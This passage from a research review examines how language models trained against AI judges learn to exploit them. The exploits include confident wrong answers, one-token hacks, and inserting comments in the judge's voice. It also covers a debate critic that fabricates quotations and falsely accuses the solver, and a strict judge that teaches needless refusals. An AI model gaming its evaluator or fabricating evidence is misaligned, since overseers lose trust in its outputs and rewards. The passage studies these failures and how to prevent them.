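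AI graders also reward errors that look right. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* reports that wrong answers from a policy trained against one judge also fooled models not used in the training. A Llama judge accepted 57% of them, up from 48% before training, and a Gemma judge accepted 92%, up from 76%. A panel that required Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to all approve an answer still accepted 55% of the wrong ones. The accepted errors were shorter than before and neatly laid out, so a preference for long answers can't explain why they were accepted.

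How far approval can outrun correctness depends on how often the policy is wrong. If c is correctness, f the false positive rate and m the share of right answers that the judge rejects, then

approval − correctness = (1 − c) · f − c · m

The gap can't exceed 1 − c, the share of answers the policy gets wrong. In the main experiment, the policy was right about 20% of the time, so the gap could be at most about 80 percentage points, and it reached 73.5. When the policy could reason at length, it was right 84% of the time, and the gap was 8.6 points out of a possible 16. The smaller gap isn't very reassuring, because developers usually train models on tasks that the models can't yet do well.

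Making the judge commit to its own answer before considering the policy's reduced its false positive rate to 1.2%, whereas telling it to recompute the answer left the rate at 72%. When a judge instructed to commit first supplied the training reward, the rate stayed at zero. This method requires a judge that can solve the problems itself, as this one nearly always could, so it offers little help when the policy can do things its judge can't.

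*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that AI judges sometimes accepted a bare opening phrase or a single symbol as correct, even when they had a reference answer to compare it against. In one training run, the trained model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Larger judges were often more vulnerable, and majority voting was not a reliable defence.

Some of a judge's mistakes spread much further than others. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". If the judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model learned that answer, but its responses to other questions hardly changed. But when the judge preferred long answers, the effect spread to new questions in all eight runs that tested it.

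A judge's doubts about a whole category can also spread to the trained model. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. The trained model then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known, although it still got 94% of these right when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". In another run, changing only the 12 verdicts raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. The problem did not show up in the model's overall accuracy or abstention rate, and a vote among five judges did not prevent it.

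These results suggest why a judge's preference for confident presentation can do more damage than ignorance of particular facts. A policy can use the same confident style on every question, but a judge's mistake about one capital doesn't help it on questions about others.

### Training a critic alongside the policy

In a mathematics experiment at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic could keep an AI judge reliable during training. Without a critic, the policy learned to insert comments in the judge's voice, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations meanwhile shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

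The researchers then trained the same model to also play a critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the critic earned the share of votes that the solver lost. Accuracy on new problems peaked about two percentage points higher than without the critic, which closed roughly 45% of the gap to training with an answer key. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling, which is the more useful result because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

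The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it won on almost every problem by writing very long critiques, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. Against a weaker judge, it made up quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often accepted these claims. Allowing the solver to reply made that judge more reliable, so rebuttals may matter more in training than they did in the tests by Arnesen, Elasky and their colleagues.

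Kenton and colleagues think debate training will end with the critic fooling the judge unless developers restrict the players. Better critics may not solve this. When the researchers used the answer key to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, the critic improved only slowly. The same model learned to classify solutions accurately when it gave the verdict itself, so the difficulty lay in convincing the judge of the truth.

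### What tests and answer keys can settle

When a test or an exact answer key determines the reward, the model has no evaluator to persuade. Such rewards suit maths problems with a single final answer, programs with thorough tests, puzzles with an exact solution, and formal proofs, where software checks that every step follows.

But an automatic check covers only part of what people want. Kenton and colleagues point out that faulty reasoning can lead to a right final answer. A program that passes incomplete tests can still be wrong, and a proof may establish a formal statement that differs from the question someone meant to ask. These checks also don't make an output readable, as the unintelligible solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' work illustrate. Rewards from an answer key also rose more on training problems than on new ones. This gap was larger than with an AI judge, and Kenton and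 colleagues don't yet understand why.

Many tasks have no complete check. Kenton and colleagues mention summaries of long documents, open-ended research and decisions that trade one value against another. Elasky and colleagues add creative writing and the design of experiments. For these, developers still depend on someone's judgement, though a program may be able to check parts of the work. Khan and colleagues' quotation tool couldn't show which answer was right, but it could expose invented evidence, and they suggest that simulators or experimental data could do the same in other fields. A genuine quotation can still mislead if the adviser leaves out the passage that contradicts it, and an opponent who has read the story has a reason to supply that passage.
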